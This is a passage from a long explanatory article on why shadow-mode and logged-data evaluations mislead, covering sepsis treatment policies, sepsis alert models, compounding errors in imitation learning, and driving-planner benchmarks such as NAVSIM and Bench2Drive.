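The methods also work only if the log contains every factor that influenced both the choice and the result. If the log leaves out case difficulty in the 1,000-case example, an analyst sees only that people chose B 26% of the time. Every B record then gets the same weight, and the estimate is 84%, the same as the raw rate. The doubly robust version doesn't help, because an outcome model trained on the same log also predicts 84%. No statistical test on the log can show that a factor is missing. Analysts have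 to ask people who know the work what they look at when they decide.

Web companies can save the probability of each logged action because their own software chose it, whereas hospitals have to estimate how likely a doctor was to choose a treatment. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) describes the no-hidden-causes assumption as probably false for sepsis treatment, because doctors probably used information that was not recorded in the database. The same problem arises when a driver slows down because a pedestrian looks distracted, but the log contains only positions and speeds.

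### The cost of long tasks

Many systems make a series of decisions before anyone knows the result. The weight of a whole series is then the product of the ratios at each step:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the new system never varies its choice, a single mismatch makes the product zero and removes the record from the estimate. Suppose the logged action matches the system's choice 5% of the time. Among 10,000 one-step records, about 500 match. For 10,000 five-step records, if the matches are independent, the expected number of complete matches is $10{,}000 \times 0.05^5$, or about 0.003. A team would need 3.2 million such records to expect one complete match. Even if the system and the person agree 90% of the time at each step, only about 12% of twenty-step tasks match throughout, again assuming independence.

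Gottesman and colleagues had this problem when they tested their program on data from 3,855 sepsis patients, with a dosing decision every four hours. On average, only 25 patients had received the treatment the program would have chosen at every decision. The researchers also built the most favourable case they could, a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, and it matched only 167 patients.

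The 25 patients who matched also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for the average patient. So the estimate for a program meant to manage long, complicated illness depended on a few people who left or died quickly.

One weighting method ranked never treating anyone as the best policy, because it evaluated that policy using only the patients who had received neither fluid nor vasopressors, and they were less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns that withholding treatment from critical patients could get a misleadingly high estimate for a similar reason, and omits such statistical estimates.

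### What became of the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician's developers reported that its treatments had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors' treatments. Critics led by Jeter then found that giving no drugs also scored higher than the doctors' treatments in most runs of this kind of estimate. In a reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) argued that the comparison was unfair. They wrote that a no-drug policy keeps only the healthiest patients in the estimate, while their program recommended more vasopressors than doctors usually gave.

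That answers the charge that the program scored well by leaving people untreated, but the matched patients could still have been unusual in other ways. The developers also reported that in 513 of the 750 patient states the program distinguishes, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its advice. A 5% match rate can be enough to study a single decision in a large database, but not a long series of them. The developers acknowledge in their reply that little can be inferred where the two policies differ.

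The developers also wrote that the program was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly to patients, and they moved on to more cautious tests. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the program against four hazards they had defined for sepsis treatment. A ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, describes a plan to run it in shadow mode in two British hospital trusts and compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This comparison can reveal strange advice, but it provides no outcomes for advice that nobody followed.

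ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* reports that the shadow-mode test presented batches of patient data to off-duty intensive care doctors. The next study was to test the feasibility of a large randomised trial by running the program at the bedside in four intensive care units, with about 64 participants. A 2026 copy of the registry record lists the study's status as unknown, with no update since February 2023.

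*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that had trained treatment policies on past records. Only three had tested their policy in a prospective human trial, and 45 had relied entirely on historical data.

In a simulator, researchers can estimate a policy's performance from logged data and then run the policy to check the estimate. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag with a simplified sepsis simulator. Estimates of a policy's performance from both a weighting method and a model-based method were high, but the policy performed poorly when run in the simulator.

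Frost and colleagues did a similar check with 30 simulated diabetes patients to test the effect of sorting records into fixed time blocks, as the AI Clinician's developers had done with four-hour blocks. If a nurse measures high blood sugar and raises the insulin dose within the same block, the sorted record can make it seem that the insulin came first. In real intensive care data, sorting reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of such pairs. In the simulator, the returns estimated from two-hour and four-hour blocks were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved.

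The estimates were fairly accurate when the original timing was kept. So estimation from logs can work, at least in a simulator where a program made the clinician's decisions and those decisions could not depend on a doctor's unrecorded impression of the patient.

### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctors

A silent model's inputs can also include doctors' recorded actions. For example, the Epic Sepsis Model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes from the patient's record, which includes what doctors have ordered. The model comes with hospital record software that covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024).

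Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined a sepsis prediction model's scores from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they included all scores up to discharge, and 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they included only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture or antibiotics. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria.

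Early scores are harder to get right because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they moved the cutoff from the formal criteria to the first order, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier timing could therefore explain more than half of the Epic model's drop at that step, and the rest is consistent with it relying on doctors' orders. The data come from one hospital and are now at least six years old, but they show how a model could achieve excellent accuracy in a silent trial without giving doctors any new information.

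Whether an alert counts as early also depends on the deadline used. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the onset time that many models learn to predict. A model could alert several hours before that onset time and still be later than the point at which clinicians would have started treatment.

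Selection persists after the alerts go live. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a study of another sepsis warning system, TREWS, as rare prospective evidence that such alerts can help. In that study, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. But the clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and they may have responded differently to patients with better prospects.

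### Situations that never reach the record

Sometimes the record lacks situations as well as outcomes. Suppose an older program reads clear X-rays and sends unclear ones to a radiologist. A hospital that tests a new program on the older one's log tests it only on clear images. Adding the radiologist's cases supplies the unclear images, but not the outcomes of a program deciding on them, so overlap is still missing. The hospital can at least run the new program silently on every image and count how often it is confident about one that the older program sent to the radiologist.

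Some driving systems leave a different gap because they save a recording only when the software and the driver disagree, as in the scheme that Weber and colleagues describe. They miss the mistakes that both make. For example, the two might disagree on 100 of 10,000 trips through a junction, and reviewers might conclude that the software was wrong in 40 and the driver in 60. If both made the same mistake on another 50 trips, the software was wrong 90 times and the driver 110 times. The saved cases give the correct difference between them, 20 mistakes, but put the software's error rate at 0.4% instead of 0.9%.

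A team can reduce this problem by also saving a random sample of trips in which no trigger fired. But the sample has to be large enough to include rare mistakes, and someone has to review recordings in which nothing seems to have happened.

### Bounds and randomised logging

When overlap is missing, an analyst can give a range instead of a single estimate. In the original example, B succeeds in 95% of the easy cases and nobody has tried it in the hard ones. A system that always chose B would succeed 19% of the time if B failed in every hard case, and 99% of the time if B succeeded in all of them. This range needs no assumption about the hard cases, but it is too wide to base a decision on.

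To allow for hidden causes, the analyst assumes a limit on how wrong the weights can be and calculates a range for the success rate. For the 1,000-case log without its difficulty column, the analyst estimates B's success rate by dividing the weighted successes by the sum of the weights. If each weight could be up to 1.5 times too large or too small, the rate lies between 70% and 92%. With a limit of 2, it lies between 57% and 96%. Only the second range contains the true rate of 67%, but the analyst cannot determine from the log which limit to use. For a long task, the weights are multiplied together, so their errors can multiply too.

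Passing such a check can also give false reassurance. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated a program for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots, using records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Overlap was so poor that simple weighting would have left an effective sample of 0.21% of the data, so Rhee used a method that models future results. The program seemed to do better than the doctors by a tiny but statistically significant 0.0101, on a scale where one grade of disability is worth 0.167.

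Rhee then calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. It was 18.37, which suggests a very robust finding. But when Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from the patients' condition before treatment, the gain shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. Stroke severity had affected the score used to judge the program, and the E-value didn't reveal this because it covers only factors missing from the data. Rhee's adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by his estimate, but the gain shrank by about three quarters. His E-value also relied on a non-standard conversion, which makes the high figure less reassuring.

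Randomised logging prevents bias from hidden causes. Whoever is in control picks some actions at random and saves the probabilities. The random choice doesn't depend on how hard a case is or what a doctor noticed, so the weights are correct even if nobody recorded those factors. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* suggests giving every eligible item some chance of being shown, which also creates overlap.

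Randomising actions goes beyond silent observation, because somebody has to carry them out. A shop can show a few customers an unusual product, but no one would randomly switch off a car's emergency braking on a public road or withhold vasopressors from a patient in shock. Doctors can randomise between two treatments when both are acceptable, including as part of a trial. Even then, the actions taken in a long task must match the system's at every step, so choosing the system's action at random 5% of the time leaves fully matched five-step tasks as rare as before.

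Randomisation also works best when one case doesn't affect another. Bottou and colleagues studied the system that places ads in Microsoft's Bing search engine. They could divide users at random, but several advertisers compete in each auction, and they thought randomising users and advertisers at once was probably impossible. Their analysis assumes that the outcome of one trial does not affect the others, which they call the isolation assumption. They note that this is only partly true, since a page full of irrelevant ads can earn money today but teach users to ignore the ads on the next page.

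## Feedback: a system's actions change the situations it meets next

Even a log with the true outcome of every possible action would cover only the situations that the person in charge brought about. The same-situations premise is that the system will meet those situations too, and about as often. When a system makes a series of decisions, that premise is in doubt from the second decision onwards, because the first has already changed what comes next.

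Lane-keeping software in shadow mode might always steer slightly too little in a bend. Each proposal is off by a degree or so, but the driver holds the car in the middle of the lane, so the car is well placed again in the next frame. Even fifty of these errors in a row have no effect on the recording. If the software were steering, the errors would add up, and it would soon have to steer back from the edge of the road, where the driver never took the car.

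### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that when a system learns by copying an expert, the gap between its performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the length of the task. The learned policy influences its own later inputs, which breaks the usual machine learning assumption that test cases come from the same source as training cases.

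The core of the argument is short. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and call it a mistake when the system does something the expert would not have done. In the expert's situations, the system makes a mistake with probability $e$ at each step. Until its first mistake it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in situations that the record covers. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e$. After that the record gives no guarantee, and in the worst case every remaining step goes badly. That makes $T - t + 1$ bad steps, counting the mistake itself. Adding up over every step at which the first mistake could come gives

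$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bad steps}] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

If the shadow error rate $e$ is only an average over the task's $T$ steps and the mistakes cluster at the start, the total number of mistakes can come close to $eT^2$. Multiplying the error rate by the number of steps would give a forecast of $eT$.

With a 1% chance of a mistake per step and no recovery, the chance of still being on course after $t$ steps is $0.99^t$. The expected number of bad steps in a task of 100 is then

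$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

where the shadow error rate suggests one. This average combines two very different kinds of run. About 37% of runs have no bad steps at all, and the rest have about 59 each. A single trial run could easily look perfect.

The gap grows with the length of the task. The same system would have about 0.5 bad steps in a 10-step task, against a forecast of 0.1, and about 900 in a 1,000-step task, against a forecast of 10. By then the growth has slowed, because the number of bad steps can't exceed the total number of steps.

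### Recovery

Most systems can recover from some mistakes. Suppose a system that has left the course returns to it with a fixed probability at each step. Every system in the following table makes a mistake in 1% of the expert's situations.

| Chance of recovery per step | Bad steps in 100 | Bad steps in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37 | 901 |
| 2% | 23 | 323 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 47 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 9.9 |

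All four systems would get the same score in shadow mode, but the forecast of 1 bad step in 100 is right only for the system that always recovers at once. With a 20% chance of recovery at each step, a mistake lasts about five steps. The number of bad steps then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, but the forecast is still too low by a factor of almost five.

Engineers need to know the chance of recovery to choose the right row, but a shadow-mode log contains little evidence about it because the driver was rarely off course. With a more careful driver, the log contains even fewer positions from which the software might have had to recover.

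The same point can be put in terms of how often each situation comes up. If the driver was within half a metre of the kerb in one frame out of 1,000, and the system at the controls would be there in one frame out of 50, then the system meets that situation 20 times as often. This factor is the density ratio. If it is at most $C$ for every situation, the system's error rate in its own situations is at most $C$ times its error rate in the driver's:

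$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[\text{error}(s)] \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\mu}[\text{error}(s)] = C e$$

Here $d_\pi$ and $d_\mu$ are the frequencies of situations under the new policy and the logged one. The expected number of mistakes in the whole task is then at most $CeT$, which is linear in the length of the task as long as $C$ doesn't grow with that length. If the system gets into even one kind of situation that the driver never visited, no finite $C$ exists and the bound no longer applies. This is the same overlap problem as before, but for situations instead of actions.

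*Feedback in Imitation Learning* distinguishes three regimes. In the easiest, the learner can reproduce the expert's policy exactly, so more recordings push $e$ towards zero and leave little error to compound. In the hardest, the learner reaches situations the expert never encountered, and only the expert can tell it what to do there. In the middle regime, which the paper calls "Goldilocks", the recordings cover everything the learner will meet, but some of it thinly. Here a team with a simulator can find out which situations the learner reaches and correct for how they differ from the recordings, without asking the expert for more demonstrations.

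The paper's corrections rely on a bounded density ratio and on "one-step recoverability", which roughly means that an expert who took over after a single mistake could correct it at once. The paper describes recoverability as often a very strong requirement. A car 20 centimetres from the centre of its lane nearly meets it, but a car that has taken the wrong motorway exit does not, nor does a software agent that has deleted the only copy of a file.

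### Training a system on its own situations

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to shift control gradually during training from the expert's policy to the learned one, so that the learned policy is trained on the situations it causes. They tested this on two video games, a kart race and Mario Bros.

A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner trains on recordings of the expert and then acts. The expert reviews the situations the learner reached and gives the right action for each. These answers are added to the training data, the learner trains again, and the cycle repeats. In its simplest form, DAgger reverses the roles in shadow mode, since the learner acts while the expert's decisions are recorded but not carried out.

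The theory behind it concerns "no-regret" learners, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Under some further assumptions, Ross and colleagues prove that such a learner must find a policy that does well on the observations its own actions produce. This removes the quadratic term, because the error rate no longer has to be extrapolated from one set of situations to another. If the error rate in the system's own situations is $e'$, the expected number of mistakes in $T$ steps is $e'T$ by definition.

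DAgger gets this by requiring someone to let an unfinished system act, in a simulator or under supervision, so the training cannot be done silently. A later silent test of the same system would again measure only its errors in the situations the driver encounters. But knowing how the system was trained gives engineers some reason to expect that it can recover, which the silent test could not show. That reason is stronger if the training situations resembled the real ones.

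### When a model copies the driver's last action

A silent system can also score well because its inputs reveal what the driver is doing. Suppose a car records ten frames a second, and the driver switches between accelerating and braking once every ten seconds on average. A rule that repeats the driver's action from the previous frame will be right in 99% of frames without using any information about the road.

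A model that has learned to repeat the previous action fails once it controls the car, because the previous action is now its own. If it starts with the brake on, it will never move, and if it starts by accelerating, it will never stop. Researchers call the underlying fault causal confusion. In the recorded data, braking follows braking because the driver is still responding to a red light, but the model has learned to brake in response to the earlier braking instead of the light.

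A system can learn such a rule without anyone writing it. When the inputs include past actions, copying them is often the easiest way for a model to reduce its training error. Removing past actions from the inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because the car's recent speed still shows whether the driver has been braking. The sepsis model that seemed to follow doctors' orders had a similar weakness.

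*Feedback in Imitation Learning* attributes such failures to covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs. While a competent driver is choosing the actions, the last action predicts the next one well. Once the model is choosing them, the combination "brake on, road clear, light green", which was rare with the driver in control, becomes permanent.

Engineers can catch the simplest cases in shadow mode by scoring the system only on frames in which the driver changed action, where the copying rule is always wrong. They can also replace the driver's previous action in the inputs with the system's own previous proposal. If the score falls sharply, the system was relying on the driver. A good result is less informative, because the speed and the camera images still come from a car that the driver controls.

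### Virtual cars with a limited lifetime

The silent-testing scheme from Darmstadt was meant to expose the silent system to the consequences of its own decisions, at least briefly. *Silent Testing der Fahrzeugsteuerung zur Identifikation von Herausforderungen und Möglichkeiten* (Ruppert, 2024), a thesis from the same university on automating trams, traces how the scheme changed. In Wachenfeld and Winner's 2015 version, engineers would review a drive and add information that became available only later, such as an object the sensors had detected too late, so that perception errors would not hide planning errors. Nobody tried this version in practice. In 2019, Wang and Winner dropped the retrospective step because of the effort and instead let the virtual car carry out its own decisions in a virtual world.

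If the virtual car brakes and the real one doesn't, the virtual car falls behind. The sensors are on the real car, so the software converts the positions of detected objects into the virtual car's frame of reference. An object 40 metres ahead of the real car is 50 metres ahead of a virtual car that is 10 metres behind it. The conversion can't add anything the sensors didn't detect, and as the gap between the two cars grows, the virtual car's surroundings become less like those it would have had if the real car had braked too.

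Each virtual car therefore has a limited lifetime. It starts from the real car's current state, drives on its own for a set period and then disappears. Wang treats this lifetime and the birth cycle, the interval at which new virtual cars start, as two key parameters. If a new car started every second and each lasted five seconds, five would be running at any time. When a sudden hazard appeared, some would have just left the driver's path and others would have followed their own for several seconds.

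The choice of lifetime is a compromise. A short lifetime keeps the surroundings realistic but hides most of the compounding, because each restart corrects the system's errors. A longer one lets errors build up, but in surroundings that become less and less realistic. In the earlier example, the system makes a mistake in 1% of steps and never recovers. If engineers restart it from the driver's position every 10 steps, they will count about 5 bad steps in 100. They will count about 22 if they restart it every 50 steps, and about 37 if they never restart it.

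Wang set four triggers to find dangerous moments. Two fire when the real car or a virtual one calls for acceleration or braking beyond a critical limit. The other two fire when that demand changes too abruptly, which can happen if the software detects an obstacle late.

Wang first tried the scheme on a few minutes of motorway driving, according to Ruppert, who knew of no use in a city. Wang and colleagues illustrated it with two simulated cases and one real case, and Wang's web page *Verification and validation* mentions demonstrations in urban and motorway traffic. These trials show that the method works as software and can pick out critical scenes. Testing whether its assessments are right would require putting the same software in control in comparable scenes.

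The other road users are the larger problem because they respond to the real car and never to the virtual one. This causes the phantom collision that Weber and colleagues describe. In the scheme of Koenig and colleagues, simulated traffic reacts to the virtual car instead. According to Ruppert, a neural network generates the other vehicles' behaviour, using the intentions that those drivers turned out to have in reality. Ruppert considers this impractical in cities, where a model would have to cover cyclists, pedestrians and all the ways people break the rules.

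*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a similar continuation for supervised driving, where an intervention cuts off the evidence. In its example, an automated car is turning left at a T-junction when the safety operator takes over and brakes to let an oncoming car pass. The driving software then continues in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the scene, where it brakes more gently than the operator did and completes the turn first while the oncoming car slows down to yield. *VP-AutoTest* takes this as a sign that the takeover was inappropriate. But the real oncoming car did not yield and went through at 19 km/h. If the simulated driver yields more readily than the real one would have, the operator may have prevented a crash.

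Ruppert did not use virtual cars. A tram follows its rails, so between stops its software mostly chooses its speed, and Ruppert judged that a simple comparison with the driver was enough for a first study. The driver's actions therefore always determined the state the software was in. This affects the evidence about planning, because the tram never follows the software's plan, but Ruppert points out that it does not affect object detection. Ruppert used the method only to find problems early in development and stated explicitly that it was not meant to prove safety.

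That division between planning and perception is useful beyond trams. A lane marking stays in the same place whatever the silent software proposes, so a silent test of marking detection comes close to the weather-station forecast. *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* applies silent testing to this task. Feedback can still affect perception, because a car that drifts towards the kerb sees the markings from an angle that a careful driver's recordings may not contain.

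### Software agents with equal scores

Software agents have the same problem, but it is easier to measure because researchers can easily let them act in a simulated environment. In *Learning to Act with Task Progress*, Gan (2026) trained small language models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent controls through text commands. A typical task is to heat a cup and put it on a table. Two of the agents learned from the same 200 demonstrations by a larger model. One agent's training data labeled each action with the current stage of the task (finding the object, processing it or delivering it). The other agent's data had the same labels shuffled among the records, so many were wrong.

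In an open-loop test, two agents, one with correct labels and one with shuffled labels, received recorded histories and chose the next action. They agreed with a rule-based expert at nearly the same rate, 48.4% for the agent with correct labels and 49.1% for the agent with shuffled labels. But when they acted for themselves on 116 tasks, the agent with correct labels completed 55.2% and the other completed 31.0%.

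Gan reports agreement scores for only one of three training runs, the one with the widest gap in completed tasks. Across all three runs, the two agents completed an average of 55.2% and 37.6% of tasks, a smaller but still large gap. Agreement is also a crude measure, because an action that differs from the expert's may still advance the task.

Gan's explanation is that an acting agent must also handle the histories its earlier choices created. Some of the other results fit this. Gan ran the agent trained with correct labels and one trained on actions alone 402 times each on new tasks, both at the same training size. About 90 runs of each agent contained five or more identical actions in a row, and nearly all of those runs failed. An action that achieves nothing leaves the situation almost unchanged, so the agent is likely to choose it again. But failing runs also last longer, which gives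 loops more time to appear, so some loops may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause.

Some steps also matter far more than others. In 52 pairs of runs on heating tasks, both agents had picked up the right object. The agent with stage labels went on to heat it in 49 runs. The agent without them did so in only 28, and often failed because it kept searching for the object it was already holding. One wrong decision at that point can lose the whole task, but an agreement score averaged over steps counts it no more than a wrong turn on the way to the kitchen.

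### Step accuracy and whole cases

A business usually cares more about whether an agent can finish a whole case than about its accuracy per step. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) studied this with a multinational company's purchasing records, covering 251,734 cases from order to payment. They built a simple agent from the first 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. In each situation, the agent chooses the step that most often came next in the past. It passes the decision to a human if the situation is rare, a lot of money is involved, or past practice varied too much.

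At one setting of the last rule, 63.7% of the agent's own decisions were correct. The agent did not consult a human in 42.3% of cases, but it completed only 16.1% of cases with no human involved and no wrong step. If every step passed to a human counts as correct, the share of successful cases rises to 49.6%, with an average of 2.26 human decisions per case.

The agent never handled a purchase, although Pal and Bhattacharya call these results "realized". They replayed recorded cases and checked each of the agent's choices against the step the company took next. After a wrong choice, the agent's next situation still came from the record, as if it had chosen correctly. They acknowledge that the log doesn't show what would have followed a different choice and that the test can't replace an online evaluation. It is an open-loop test with stricter scoring, in which a single mismatch fails the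 case. Replaying recorded conversations to a new language model is also open-loop, because the user's later messages were replies to the old model.

Long tasks fail partly because every step has to go right, and the study captures this effect. Engineers can estimate it from a silent log more accurately than with a formula that treats errors as independent. For the purchasing agent, that formula predicted that 40.4% of cases would succeed with human help, but 49.6% did in the replay, because correct choices tended to occur together in routine cases.

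Feedback is a separate effect that the replay leaves out. If the agent recorded an invoice twice, the real system would contain a duplicate, and the agent's next decision would start from there. Pal and Bhattacharya found that more than 12% of the recorded steps were combinations of situation and action with fewer than 1,000 examples. But they estimate how often the agent will meet each situation from the company's own log, which assumes that the agent will meet the same situations. An agent that caused many duplicates would be in rare situations much more often than they estimate.

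The replay could also underestimate the agent. If two steps can be done in either order, the agent fails the case if it doesn't use the clerk's order. So 16.1% could be too high or too low as a forecast of what the agent would achieve alone, and a longer log of the clerks' work would not show which.

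## How well driving tests on recorded data predict driving

Driving researchers have tested many planners both on recordings and while controlling a car, nearly always a simulated one. A planner is the software that decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. The recordings are older than a shadow-mode log, but in both cases the planner's proposals don't affect the next frame. Comparing the two scores therefore tests the known-outcomes and same-situations premises. It reveals little about whether people would change their habits, because simulated drivers follow fixed rules.

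### What the scores count

The oldest score is the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. It takes little compute, but it treats every departure from the human's choice as an error, so a planner scores badly if it safely stays behind a slow car that the driver overtook. The score also barely penalises a planner that clips the kerb while otherwise following the driver's path closely.

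*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that estimates where a plan would lead. The planner receives real sensor data from one moment and commits to a plan for four seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along that plan while everyone else on the road repeats their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

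NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and one half if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is the car's progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner estimates to be safely possible. TTC is 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision at its current speed and heading, and C measures comfort. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores 0 overall, regardless of the other terms. A safe, comfortable plan that covers half the possible distance scores 9.5/12, or 0.79.

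Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated towns. The planner drives 220 short routes among vehicles that react to it. According to the Bosch study *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the score for each route is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

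### Distance from the human's path

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator. They measured how far each network's steering angle differed from an expert program's on recorded drives, then let the networks steer on 25 trips with other traffic. For the half of the networks with the lowest error, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed in a town not used in training had a strength of only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relation) to 1.

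Two of the networks had similar average errors on the recordings. One crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A turn takes up only a few frames, so even a mistake that causes a crash hardly changes the average.

Test error predicted driving much better when the test data changed. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, the correlation rose to 0.77. Those images resemble what a network would see if the car had already turned off its line, so the test included some of the situations that the network's own errors would cause. Changing the error measure also improved the predictions. In 12 comparisons between training choices, the network with the lowest squared error was the best driver 6 times, and the network with the lowest error relative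 to the size of the expert's steering angle was the best driver 10 times.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found that planners ranked in nearly opposite order on the recorded-data test and the driving test. They used nuPlan, a simulator that starts from recorded traffic and gives planners the true positions of everything around them. In the driving test, the simulated traffic reacts to the planner. Both tests are scored from 0 to 100.

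| Planner | Method | On recordings | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 77 |

IDM is a formula, more than twenty years old, for following the car in front. It keeps to the middle of its lane and sometimes picks a different lane from the human driver, which lowers its score on recorded data but not when it drives. PDM-Open predicts the human's path very well, but in one example its small errors accumulated, as the previous section described, until the car left the road.

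The same study shows that a planner's score on recordings can double without any change in how the car drives. Dauner and colleagues built a hybrid planner that kept the first two seconds of each PDM-Closed plan and used a network to adjust the rest to look more like a human's path. This raised the score on recordings, which covers eight seconds of each plan, from 42 to 84. The car drove exactly as before, and its driving score stayed at 92, because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds.

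A planner can even get a good distance score without any input showing the road. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested a small network whose only inputs were the car's own motion and a command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, its average distance from the human's path was 0.35 metres. Two much larger camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, averaged 0.46 and 0.37 metres when they also received the car's motion.

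Li and colleagues then fed VAD blank images. It could no longer detect any objects, yet its average distance from the human's path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed it received, with the cameras working, raised the distance to 3.19 metres. About 74% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where carrying on as before is usually right. A planner that relies on this has nearly the same fault as the model that repeats the driver's last action. The experiment shows that the score can miss a planner's failure to detect objects, but it doesn't show how badly each planner would have driven, because Li and colleagues didn't let any of them drive.

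### Counting crashes and progress instead

NAVSIM excludes scenes in which holding speed and direction would have scored above 80 out of 100. Removing these scenes lowered that strategy's average score from 79 to about 21 and raised the human driver's from 91 to 95. A network that received only the car's motion and a navigation goal scored 66, while the best planners with cameras or laser scanners in the original comparison scored 84.

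*NAVSIM* also compared its score with closed-loop results in nuPlan for 151 planners. For every type of planner, the score predicted those results better than a distance-based score did. One reason is that any safe path can score highly, even if the human driver took a different one. Shortening the simulated drives from 15 seconds to 4 improved the agreement, and left less time for errors to accumulate. Some of the agreement arises because NAVSIM's score is a reworked version of nuPlan's closed-loop score.

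The second version of NAVSIM adds situations that the human driver never reached. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) generate images from places where the car might be after four seconds, up to two metres to either side of the human's position. The planner makes a new plan from each place in a second stage, and places near the end of its first plan count for more. The scores from the two stages are then multiplied. For 83 planners, the correlation with closed-loop scores was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Like the side cameras in CARLA, the extra images test whether a planner can recover from being slightly off course, but only once, four seconds into the drive.

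### Eight planners with both scores

Wang and colleagues went through published results for 15 driving systems and found eight with both a NAVSIM score and a Bench2Drive score.

| System | NAVSIM | Rank | Bench2Drive | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.0 | 2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.2 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.8 | 5 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.2 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.9 | 4 |
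| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.7 | 6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 60.0 | 7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.8 | 8 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. If $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of systems, then, without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$\rho$ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are exactly reversed. Here the squared differences add up to 8, so $\rho = 1 - 48/504$, or 0.90. For the six nuPlan planners in the earlier table, the same formula gives −0.77.

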